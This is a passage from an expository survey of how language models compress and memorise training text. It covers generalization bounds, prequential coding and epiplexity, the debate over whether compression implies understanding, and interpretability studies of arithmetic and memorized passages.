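The same counting idea can limit how much worse a model does on new text than on its training text. Only a few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large sample well by luck. The simplest result of this kind is an Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

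expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √((W ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m)

Here W is the length of the model's description in bits, m is the number of independent training examples, and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. The penalty grows with the square root of W/m.

Language models violate two of the bound's assumptions. One is that the loss has an upper limit, which fails because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues solved this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. If that share is 1 percent and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits.

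The other problem is that tokens aren't independent. "York" is much more likely after "New" than elsewhere. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore counted whole documents as examples, which made m far smaller and the penalty far larger. To keep W small, they trained a version of GPT-2 with a heavily restricted form of LoRA called SubLoRA. SubLoRA learns only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to a randomly initialized network.

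| Version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | Guaranteed bits per token | Measured bits per token on new text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

This was the first useful guarantee for a language model, but the SubLoRA model it covered was poor and often wrote ungrammatical text. The guarantee of 12.12 bits is no better than what a frequency table achieves. The ordinary model was much better, but its guarantee was useless because the model's description was too long for the number of documents.

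The guarantees did reflect some structure in the language. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence during training, the guarantees became weaker.

### Counting tokens as examples

In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues found a way to let m count tokens instead of documents. At each position, they compare the actual loss with the expected loss given the text so far. The difference is zero on average whatever text came before, so the differences tend to cancel out even though the tokens depend on one another. Azuma's inequality limits how far their sum can drift from zero.

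They could then give guarantees for ordinary models after rounding the parameters:

| Model | Tokens in the evaluation data set | Guaranteed bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
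| Llama 2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The guarantees are weaker for larger models because their descriptions are longer. The Llama models used 2 bits per parameter, so the square root in the bound is about 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If the possible losses span 20 bits, the penalties are about 1.3 and 4 bits. The largest model probably predicts new text best, but this data set is too small to guarantee it.

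These guarantees apply only to contexts from the data set with a newly drawn next token, not to entirely new documents. They still rule out pure memorization, because many sentences could continue in several ways, and a model that had stored only the original continuation would do badly when a different one came up.

In the same paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the models' parameters more coarsely, recall of the random sequences declined much faster than recall of the formula-generated ones.

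Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduced the penalty further. Let C be the model's description length divided by the number of training tokens, in natural-logarithm units (nats). For a vocabulary of V tokens, their penalty is roughly

C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + loss from rounding the parameters

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term is now usually proportional to C itself instead of its square root, which helps when C is small.

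In a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.1 and the penalty is 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. With a training loss of about 2.9 bits, the model is guaranteed to need at most about 5.5 bits per token, compared with nearly 16 for uniform guessing.

Llama 3 8B has almost 1,900 training tokens per parameter, so C is only 0.006 even at the full 16 bits per parameter. If the formula holds at that scale and we ignore repeated text, the penalty is about 0.3 bits per token. The more the training text exceeds the model's size, the smaller the difference between training and test loss can be.

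### Estimating what a model has learned

All these calculations use the size of the stored parameters, possibly after rounding. That size can be far larger than the amount of information they gained from training. For example, a short program and a random seed are enough to recreate an untrained network of any size.

Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text with its model, the receiver decodes it, and both train their models on it in exactly the same way. They then use the improved models for the next piece, and so on. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model.

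The total length of this code is the sum of the losses on each piece just before the model trains on it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this length includes no penalty for the number of parameters. Delétang and colleagues note that one could measure language models as compressors this way, adding only the size of the training script.

Researchers estimate the information in the model alone by subtracting the text's code length under the finished model from its prequential code length. Suppose a model trains on three blocks of 1,000 tokens in turn, and encoding each block just before training on it takes 10, 5 and 4 bits per token. The prequential code length is then 19,000 bits. If the finished model encodes the same text at 3 bits per token, or 9,000 bits in total, the estimate is 10,000 bits. On a graph of the loss during training,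 this is the area between the curve and its final level.

The subtraction is only a heuristic, because both code lengths are upper limits on the true information content, and the difference between two upper limits isn't necessarily an upper limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the idea a firmer basis by proving that, apart from a correction term, the extra length of the prequential code is at least the description length of the trained parameters. That description length is relative to the parameters that the same training algorithm tends to produce.

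Finzi and colleagues applied the prequential estimate to Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters:

bits learned ≈ 600,000 × √parameters

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 19 billion bits, more than the 16 billion needed to store the parameters at 16 bits each. So the estimate is clearly too high for small models. For models above roughly 20 billion parameters, the formula gives fewer bits than a 4-bit version of the model takes up, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters.

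If this slow growth continues, larger models will contain less information per parameter, even though they are trained on proportionally more text. The 2025 paper doesn't explain why the loss curves have the shape that leads to this result.

### Epiplexity

In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proposed a general measure of the structure that a learner can find in data. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from a two-part code, which consists of a model and the data encoded with that model. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, choose the one that minimizes

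length of P + average code length of the data under P

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity. The second part, the code length of the data, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

Random coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives each side a probability of one half. A simple repeating pattern also has very little, because a short program predicts it completely. Data have high epiplexity if a long program predicts them well enough to make up for its extra length.

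The time limit matters for data such as the output of a good pseudorandom generator. A short program produced the numbers, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but nobody can predict them in a reasonable time without the secret starting value. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues prove that such data have nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The data also look random to a language model in training, with almost no structure to learn.

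No one can search through all programs, so the researchers use trained neural networks. Besides the prequential estimate, they use requential coding, which *Requential Coding* (2026) describes in detail. In this method, a student model trains on text that a teacher model generates. The receiver already has the current student, so the sender transmits only enough information to turn the student's predictions into a sample from the teacher. The number of bits needed roughly equals the difference between the two models' predictions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), however unpredictable the text is.

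The result is an actual code for the student's parameters, so it has a firmer basis than the subtraction, but it is 2 to 10 times slower to compute. The prequential estimate is typically several times higher, although the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order.

### Estimates for text

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues used requential coding to compare web text, chess games and small images, with about 5 billion tokens of each and models of up to 160 million parameters. The text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even in the text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

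For larger amounts of text, they combined the prequential estimate with the Chinchilla formula. With unlimited computation, their equations give the following values for a trillion tokens:

| Part of the code | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Epiplexity | 90 billion bits | 0.09 bits |
| Time-bounded entropy | 2.7 trillion bits | 2.7 bits |

On this estimate, about 3 percent of the information in a trillion tokens is structure that a model can learn. The rest, which makes up most of a training set's compressed size, is detail that even a very good model would fail to predict. A model can generalize perfectly without storing this detail.

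The estimate for structure is probably much too high. For 15 trillion tokens, the same equation gives about 620 billion bits, whatever the model's size. Llama 3 8B was trained on that much text, but its parameters can hold at most 128 billion bits, so the equation overstates what this model learned by a factor of at least 4.8. One likely reason is that the prequential method also counts information that a model learns and later loses, as Banaei and colleagues observed with single documents. The equation also relies on a loss formula that DeepMind fitted to much smaller training sets.

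Epiplexity may help developers choose training data. In one experiment, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board position placed either before or after the moves. Placing it first made the text harder to predict but raised its epiplexity. The models trained that way were also more accurate after further training on a new task, judging which side was ahead. But both groups of models did about equally well on chess puzzles, and the researchers stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

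The measure also doesn't separate rules from frequently repeated facts. If a founding year takes 9 bits to store and appears in a hundred documents, a program that contains it can save up to 900 bits, so the year counts as structure. A year that appears only once takes as many bits to store as it saves.

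## What the gap leaves open: shallow statistics or deeper structure

A model that saves far more bits on its training text than its parameters contain must reuse regularities across many texts. Some people go further and conclude from the gap that the model understands what it has read. Written out, the longer argument has four steps:

1. The model can't store its training text, so it has to compress it.
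2. It compresses the text well, so it has found regularities in it.
3. These regularities are the ones that produced the text, such as the rules of grammar and arithmetic and the way the world works.
4. A model that has found them understands the text.

The first two steps hold for models that predict well, but not for overfull models that predict badly. The savings theorem behind these steps covers any regularity, including the fact that "the" often follows "of", so other evidence is needed to show that a model has found the rules behind the text or that it understands.

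### Few connections and shared structure

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the longer argument. In a 2024 interview with the entrepreneur Joel Hellermark, he said that a language model has to fit an enormous amount of knowledge into relatively few connections (its parameters), and that the efficient way to do this is to encode what different subjects have in common. His example was GPT-4's answer when asked why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that the energies and time scales are very different, but that both involve a chain reaction. A hotter heap produces heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces them faster. Hinton believes the model had recognized this similarity and used it to save space.

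A made-up example shows how many bits a shared description can save. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe how a chain reaction develops, and the training text covers 50 processes of this kind. Describing each one separately takes 50,000 bits, while a single shared description plus 100 bits for what is specific to each process takes 6,000.

The argument gets stronger as predictions improve. A model can easily learn common word pairs, but after that it has to learn less obvious regularities to lower its loss further. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name well, a model has to infer something from the clues.

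This is a good reason to expect some deep structure in a good predictor, but it doesn't establish any particular case. At 2 bits per parameter, the 44,000 bits saved in the calculation above correspond to 22,000 parameters, so a model with hundreds of billions could easily hold the longer description. Training also doesn't always find the shorter one, as Basareh and colleagues saw when they tuned their networks less thoroughly. And GPT-4's training data may have included a comparison between compost and chain reactions.

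### Tables of word sequences

The idea that a learner with limited memory or time needs something better than a list of what it has encountered is much older than large language models. *Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963) starts from the fact that people produce and understand an unlimited variety of new sentences. This alone shows that they don't work from a list of the sentences they have heard. Miller and Chomsky call this example trivial.

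Their more serious target was a table that gives the probability of each word after every possible sequence of k words. Such a table is now called an n-gram model, where n is k + 1. Text generated from one looks more like English as k grows. A sample in which each word depends on the previous four begins "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms".

Miller and Chomsky objected that such a table "has far too many parameters". With a vocabulary of D words, it needs up to Dᵏ rows. Their example begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and, after a clause about next year, ends with "are from California". The verb "are" has to agree with "people", 15 words earlier, so k must be at least 15. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, that makes 10⁴⁵ rows. Even if only four kinds of word could follow at each point, there would still be 4¹⁵ rows, or about a billion.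 In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig quotes Chomsky's conclusion that nobody can seriously propose that a child learns a billion parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, or about three years.

This argument is about learning time and the amount of text, whereas the capacity gap is about storage. A language model has far more text to learn from than a child. Kornai, in *Probabilistic Grammars and Languages*, estimates that a child could hear at most a billion sentences, and notes that machine learning doesn't have this shortage. But the objection to a complete table still holds, because Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens can contain at most 15 trillion of the 10⁴⁵ possible contexts, and the table would have no data for almost any new one.

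A statistical model can be much smaller than a complete table, so the gap doesn't show that a learner needs grammar. Norvig points out that a learner doesn't have to set the parameters one by one. Smoothing, for example, gives a small probability to all sequences that never occurred in the training text.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, demonstrated this with a pair of sentences from Chomsky's earlier work. "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical nonsense, and "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless" isn't even grammatical. Chomsky had argued that any statistical model would rule out both for the same reason, since neither had ever occurred. Pereira's model looks only at the previous word, but it sorts words into 16 overlapping classes, which it learns from newspaper text:

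P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(next word | class) × P(class | previous word)

where the sum runs over the classes. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 10 billion entries. The class model needs only 2 × 16 × 100,000 = 3.2 million parameters. It made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the other one. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and no classes, trained on books published between 1800 and 1954, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

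Pereira's model generalizes to sentences outside its training text, which can be far larger than the model. So it can satisfy the first two steps of the longer argument. But it loses the information about "people" long before it reaches "are", and nobody would say it understands English.

### How long could a lookup table keep up a conversation?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could talk sensibly without thinking. He meant it as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To build Block's machine, programmers would write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. The machine would find the listed conversations that begin like the current one, pick one, and type the next sentence from it.

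Block thinks that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so two systems could respond identically to everything even if only one of them is intelligent.

The list would be impossibly long. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences per test, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

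In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts this reply but argues that it makes no practical difference. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a table of them soon becomes too large to store. He uses a deliberately generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits for the storage capacity of the observable universe. A table of that size can cover conversations that carry up to log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or about 670, bits. At 5 bits per word, this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

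The judge can't try every question, so Shieber also has to argue from a sample to the whole. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible inputs, the chance that it handles more than three-quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones is below 1 in 500. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is below 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that passes therefore almost certainly has the general ability, which a table small enough to exist can't provide.

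Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time needed to fetch an answer. A store the size of the universe would be useless in a conversation, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. This delay lowers the limit on conversation length to about 27 seconds, even if every smallest meaningful volume of space holds one bit. A sphere with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could sustain 5.6 seconds of conversation. In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds".

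The same formula applies to language models. The parameters of Llama 3 8B contain 128 billion bits, and log₂ of that number is 37. A table of this size could cover all conversations of about seven words. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about 7 trillion bits, the limit is between eight and nine words. Both models can respond sensibly to much longer inputs that nobody has written before, so neither can be such a table.

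However, Shieber's argument only answers the objection that a machine that passes the test could be a table. He states that it doesn't prove the machine is intelligent, which would require the further premise that anything able to converse sensibly without exponential storage is intelligent.

Block had already described a machine that challenges this premise. It would combine a small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA looked for keywords in the user's message. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody," it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block expected such tricks only to postpone the explosion in storage, but perhaps for long enough to imitate ordinary human conversation. A collection of tricks can be compact, so a machine's small size doesn't rule out that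 it relies on one.

### A blurry copy of the web

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case that language models compress text using only shallow statistics in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay in The New Yorker in February 2023. A JPEG file keeps the general look of a photograph but discards fine detail, and a program fills in the missing parts with plausible guesses. Chiang suggests that a chatbot does the same with text. It can't store the exact words, so it answers in new ones, and readers take the rephrasing as a sign of understanding. In his view, if it had enough room to quote its sources word for word, we would be less impressed and think of it as a search engine.

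On this view, a model paraphrases because of the capacity gap, and its paraphrasing is no evidence of understanding. This is a fair point about style. But language models predict new text almost as well as their training text, whereas a blurry image doesn't help anyone predict a new photograph. The model must therefore have kept something more general than a rough copy of each page.

Chiang accepts that compression can lead to understanding. He imagines a file with a million arithmetic problems and says that the best way to compress it would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. As evidence that models hadn't worked out those principles, he cited GPT-3, whose accuracy fell to about 10 percent on sums of five-digit numbers. Later models do far better, so this evidence is out of date, although a higher score doesn't show how they get their answers.

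In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen tested how much of a model's behaviour simple statistics can describe. He built sets of rules from counts of short token sequences in the training data. A rule may ignore some of the preceding tokens, so it can apply to contexts that do not appear verbatim in that data. The transformer and the best-fitting rule chose the same most likely token for 79 percent of predictions on simple children's stories and 68 percent of those on Wikipedia.

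These percentages overstate how well the rules would predict on their own, because for each context Nguyen selected the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's. The rules therefore describe the model's predictions but can't replace the model. Many tokens are also so easy that almost any method predicts them, such as "York" after "New". A large model's usefulness may come mostly from the other 21 to 32 percent. Still, the study shows that much of next-token prediction doesn't require anything deep.

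### How models add

Arithmetic is a good test case because we know the rule that produced the text and can calculate when a model lacks the space to memorize every answer and must use a rule. There are about a million pairs of numbers with up to three digits, and each sum takes about 11 bits, so a complete table takes 11 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the table fits in 5.5 million parameters, less than a thousandth of Llama 3 8B. For numbers with up to six digits, the table would take about 21 trillion bits, over 160 times the model's hard storage limit.

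A model that can't fit a table of answers doesn't necessarily use the textbook method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined several models, including Llama 3 8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They located the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic by changing internal values and checking the effect on the answer. Many neurons in those parts responded to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fit it.

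For 226 − 68, for example, one group of neurons might make results between 150 and 180 more likely, and another might do the same for results that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both, and a few more patterns can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues found that such combinations explain most of the models' accuracy. The method is neither a stored table nor the procedure taught in school, and they call it a "bag of heuristics".

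In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found more organization in these calculations. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle with ten positions, adding 7 and 8 means moving seven places from 0 and then eight more, which ends at position 5, the last digit of 15. This method works for any pair of digits, so it is closer to a general procedure than to a set of separate patterns.

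*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes two parallel calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another calculated the last digit from 6 and 9, and together they produced 95. Asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying the one. The part that calculates the last digit was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic problems, such as lists of references in which the year can be calculated from the journal's volume number.

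These results make "shallow" and "deep" look like the ends of a scale, but they don't overturn the earlier study. Claude's last-digit calculation resembles a small lookup table, but the model uses it wherever addition comes up. Limited capacity favours this kind of reuse, though it doesn't favour the addition method taught in school over any other compact method.

Norvig gives a simple example of why identical predictions don't reveal the method that produced them. If n judges all shake hands with one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. For a court of up to nine judges, a table with ten entries gives the same answers as the formula. For ten judges, the formula gives 45, but the table has no entry. Norvig also recalls the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that, for complex problems, many different models often fit the data about equally well.

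Performance on new problems is therefore more informative than a good fit to old text. In 2026, AI systems proved long-open conjectures, which is strong evidence against mere recall. But this evidence comes from the novelty of the results and does not depend on the capacity gap.

### A word table with the same capacity gap

A developer could build an n-gram table from Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens and delete the least useful entries until it takes up 16 GB, the size of Llama 3 8B at 16 bits per parameter. The compressed training text would be about 300 times larger than either the table or the model. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the model understands its text, because the table has the same gap without any such understanding.

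In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants and colleagues at Google counted about 300 billion different n-grams of up to five words in 2 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes per entry, 16 GB has room for about 5 billion, so the developer would have to delete about 98% of them.

Such a table would still pass the savings test. A good five-word table encodes news text in roughly 6 bits per word, or about 5 bits per token, which is 6 bits per token less than a code based on token frequencies alone. On 15 trillion tokens, it would save 90 trillion bits, about 700 times its own size. The table therefore provably reuses regularities across texts, as expected, since it consists of common phrases.

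The model saves more than the table does. Researchers compared the two approaches on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news sentences that Chelba and colleagues published in 2013 with results for a five-word table. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz et al., 2016) tested a recurrent network, an older type of language model, and *Transformer-XL* (Dai et al., 2019) tested a transformer.

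| Model | Parameters or table entries | Perplexity per word | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word table | 1.76 billion | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| Recurrent network | 1.04 billion | 30.0 | 4.9 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.8 billion | 21.8 | 4.4 |

The transformer needs 1.6 fewer bits per word than the table, with fewer than half as many parameters as the table has entries. Both were measured on new text, so the transformer's advantage can't come from stored sentences.

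The savings theorem applies to Llama 3 8B, with the 16 GB table as the baseline, only if the model beats the table by more than 0.0085 bits per token. Even a lead of 1 bit per token would save 15 trillion bits relative to the table over the whole training text, more than 100 times what the model's parameters contain. Assuming such a lead means extrapolating from the benchmark, which has less than a billion words of training text, and a table built from much more text would do better. But a 1-bit lead would have to shrink more than a hundredfold before the theorem no longer applied.

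A much larger table can predict text better than a pruned one. Liu, Min and colleagues, in *Infini-gram* (2024), indexed 5 trillion tokens so that a program can look up a sequence of any length. To predict a token, the program finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the index, then counts which tokens followed it. Its top prediction was correct for 47 percent of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29 percent for a five-token table.

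The index takes up about 7 bytes per token and the text only about 4, so there is no capacity gap. For 15 trillion tokens, the index would take up 105 TB, over 6,000 times as much as Llama 3 8B. The method also gives a probability of zero to any continuation that never followed the matching words, so on its own it can't encode new text. When Liu and colleagues combined its predictions with those of neural models, the combination predicted text considerably better than the neural models alone. The index contains many exact passages that didn't fit in the neural models or appeared too rarely in their training data to be memorized.

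### How shallow can a better baseline be?

If a model predicts text better than an n-gram table, it must use regularities that the table lacks, but these may be simple too. Norvig discusses sentences such as "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment." With enough repetitions of "ever", "she" falls outside the fixed number of preceding words that a table covers, so the table can't determine whether "fiddle" or "fiddles" is correct. A tiny program that stores only whether the subject was "I" or "she" gets it right every time.

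Other simple additions help in the same way. A program can raise the probability of words that have already occurred in the document, since a name mentioned once will probably come up again. It can also look for an earlier occurrence of the last few words and copy what came next. A fair baseline for "shallow statistics" should include these methods, and the best combination that fits into 16 GB is unknown.

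Each baseline that the model beats by a sufficient margin rules out one more simple explanation, but there is no natural point at which to stop testing stronger baselines. If any program of up to 16 GB is allowed as a baseline, the language model itself qualifies and the surplus is zero. Measuring how far a model goes beyond shallow statistics therefore requires first deciding which programs count as shallow, and information theory does not define this.

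### From structure to understanding

Even if a model did contain the process that produced its text, whether it understood the text would depend on what understanding requires. Block imagines a computer that calculates the movements of all the particles in a philosopher's body and types whatever the philosopher would have typed. It needs no exponential storage, and it contains the process behind the answers in full detail. Block still thinks the computer is only calculating particle movements, not doing philosophy.

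Block made a related claim about a computer that emulates a person's mental processes. Shieber finds it hard to distinguish from John Searle's view that no program can understand anything merely by manipulating symbols, and he reports that Block later said the claim went too far. Anyone who agrees with Searle will reject the last step of the longer argument, however well a model compresses data. People who think understanding means having the right abilities may accept that step, but they then need evidence that the model has those abilities.

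Miller and Chomsky proposed a practical standard for judging models of human speakers: compare the model's limitations with our own. A person who has learned to add makes more mistakes with longer numbers, but hardly any that depend on which pairs of numbers appeared in their schoolbooks. A model that relies on partial patterns should fail on the pairs its patterns don't cover, even when the numbers are short. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, could differ completely in this respect.

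## Where memorized text and shared rules sit in the weights

Counting bits can't show how a model divides its capacity between stored text and shared rules. Researchers have tried to find out by examining the weights, removing some of them, and building models that keep stored material in a separate place.

### Keys and values

MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer's layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described them as a kind of lookup. Such a layer has two matrices. Each row of the first is a key, and the matching row of the second is a value. The layer multiplies its input by every key, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the values in proportion to what remains:

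output = Σ max(0, input · keyᵢ) × valueᵢ

In one illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", such as "We waited for a". The matching value makes "while" more likely as the next word.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in each set of passages and found at least one for every key. Passages for keys in the lower layers often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while those for keys in the upper layers more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

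These "memories" mostly capture patterns shared across texts rather than stored passages. For example, a key for television shows responds to many different texts. Each layer also combines the values of many keys. A typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of any individual value.

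Adapters on MLP layers stored more random text than adapters on attention layers, but GPT-2 models without any MLP layers could still store 2 bits of facts per parameter. So we can't simply assign memorized content to the MLP layers and shared rules to the attention layers.

### Separating weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted weights by how widely the model uses them. Their measure is the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, the increase is about

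½ × curvature × (size of the move)²

A direction that the model uses only to recite one passage has high curvature for that passage and almost none for other texts. If its curvature is 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 for every text. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore damage recitation more than general abilities.

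The full curvature of a large model is too big to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It splits each weight matrix into components and estimates their curvature from statistics on the matrix's inputs and on the gradients at its output. In OLMo 2 7B, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept the components with the highest curvature, which made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.

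| Ability | Share of the original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model recited nearly all of the test passages. Afterwards, it recited the 48-token continuations of 3.4 percent of the passages from its training data, and 16.1 percent of a set of historical quotations. The edit also made the model worse at predicting new text, increasing its loss from 4.25 to 4.51 bits per token.

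Common facts survived better than rare ones. The model's score for naming a country's largest city hardly changed, while its score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent. This fits the averaging argument, since more texts rely on a common fact.

The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret, because the edited model may have lost either stored sums or precise calculations that few other tasks use. In one word problem about sheep, it gave exactly the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open. Low curvature therefore suggests that a component has a narrow use, which isn't necessarily memorization.

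An experiment with images gives a clearer case because the researchers gave random labels to 10 percent of the training pictures, so they knew which answers the model had to memorize. After a similar edit, the model gave the random label for 3.5 percent of these pictures, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

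For text, the recitation scores may make memorized text and shared rules look more separate than they are, because one wrong token spoils an exact match. The edited model's output differed from the original passages by edits equal to 70 percent of their length on average, but a single early mistake can change everything after it. Merullo and colleagues kept 60 percent of the curvature, which is not a share of the model's weights or bits, so the experiment doesn't show how much capacity recitation had used.

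### Recitation uses general language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that reciting memorized text overlaps heavily with ordinary prediction. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on the same data, but inserted new passages into the data for one copy and kept the other as a control.

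The control had never seen the passages that the first copy memorized, but it correctly predicted about a quarter of their tokens. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues transplanted internal values from the first copy into the control. They compared transplanting a layer's output with transplanting only its input, so that the control's own weights did that layer's calculation. In most layers, transplanting the input was more than half as effective at producing the next memorized token as transplanting the output. In a few lower layers it was only about 30 percent as effective, so those layers probably hold more information about the passages.

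A single transplant sometimes made the control produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. The information about a passage therefore seems to be spread over many positions and layers.

The models also memorized natural passages more easily than the same passages with their tokens shuffled, and later versions of a model memorized longer stretches than earlier ones. This may be because a model has less to store when it already predicts the text well. If it predicts a passage at 3 bits per token, it has to store at most 3 more bits per token to recite it, while a shuffled passage takes many more. On this view, the model stores corrections to its general predictions and needs both to recite the text.

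*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar relationship in models that memorized noisy training examples in a reasoning task. The connections needed for general solutions appeared to be a subset of those needed to recall the noisy answers.

This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' results. Removing the corrections can stop recitation while leaving most general abilities intact, even if recitation depends on those abilities. But a passage the model no longer recites may still be partly stored. Huang and colleagues tested methods for removing memorized text from a small GPT-Neo model. For two of the methods, the model fully recited 22 percent of the passages from the original prompts, and 56 percent when the researchers also tried prompts with shifted starting points or similar words. Shifting the prompts also raised the average length of text that the curvature-edited model recited from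 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### Frequent and rare passages

If other training data keep overwriting a stored passage, the model has to see that passage repeatedly to keep it. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined this by following memorized passages through the training of Pythia models. They compared 32 passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with 32 that appeared at most five times. Two control groups consisted of passages with similar numbers of copies that the models hadn't memorized.

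The main measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between two directions in the space of weights. It is positive if a training update lowers the loss on a passage and negative if the update raises it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment between a passage and the update from that passage was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent passages, about 0.25 for rare ones, and 0.18 for the controls. Each exposure thus lowered the loss more for memorized passages.

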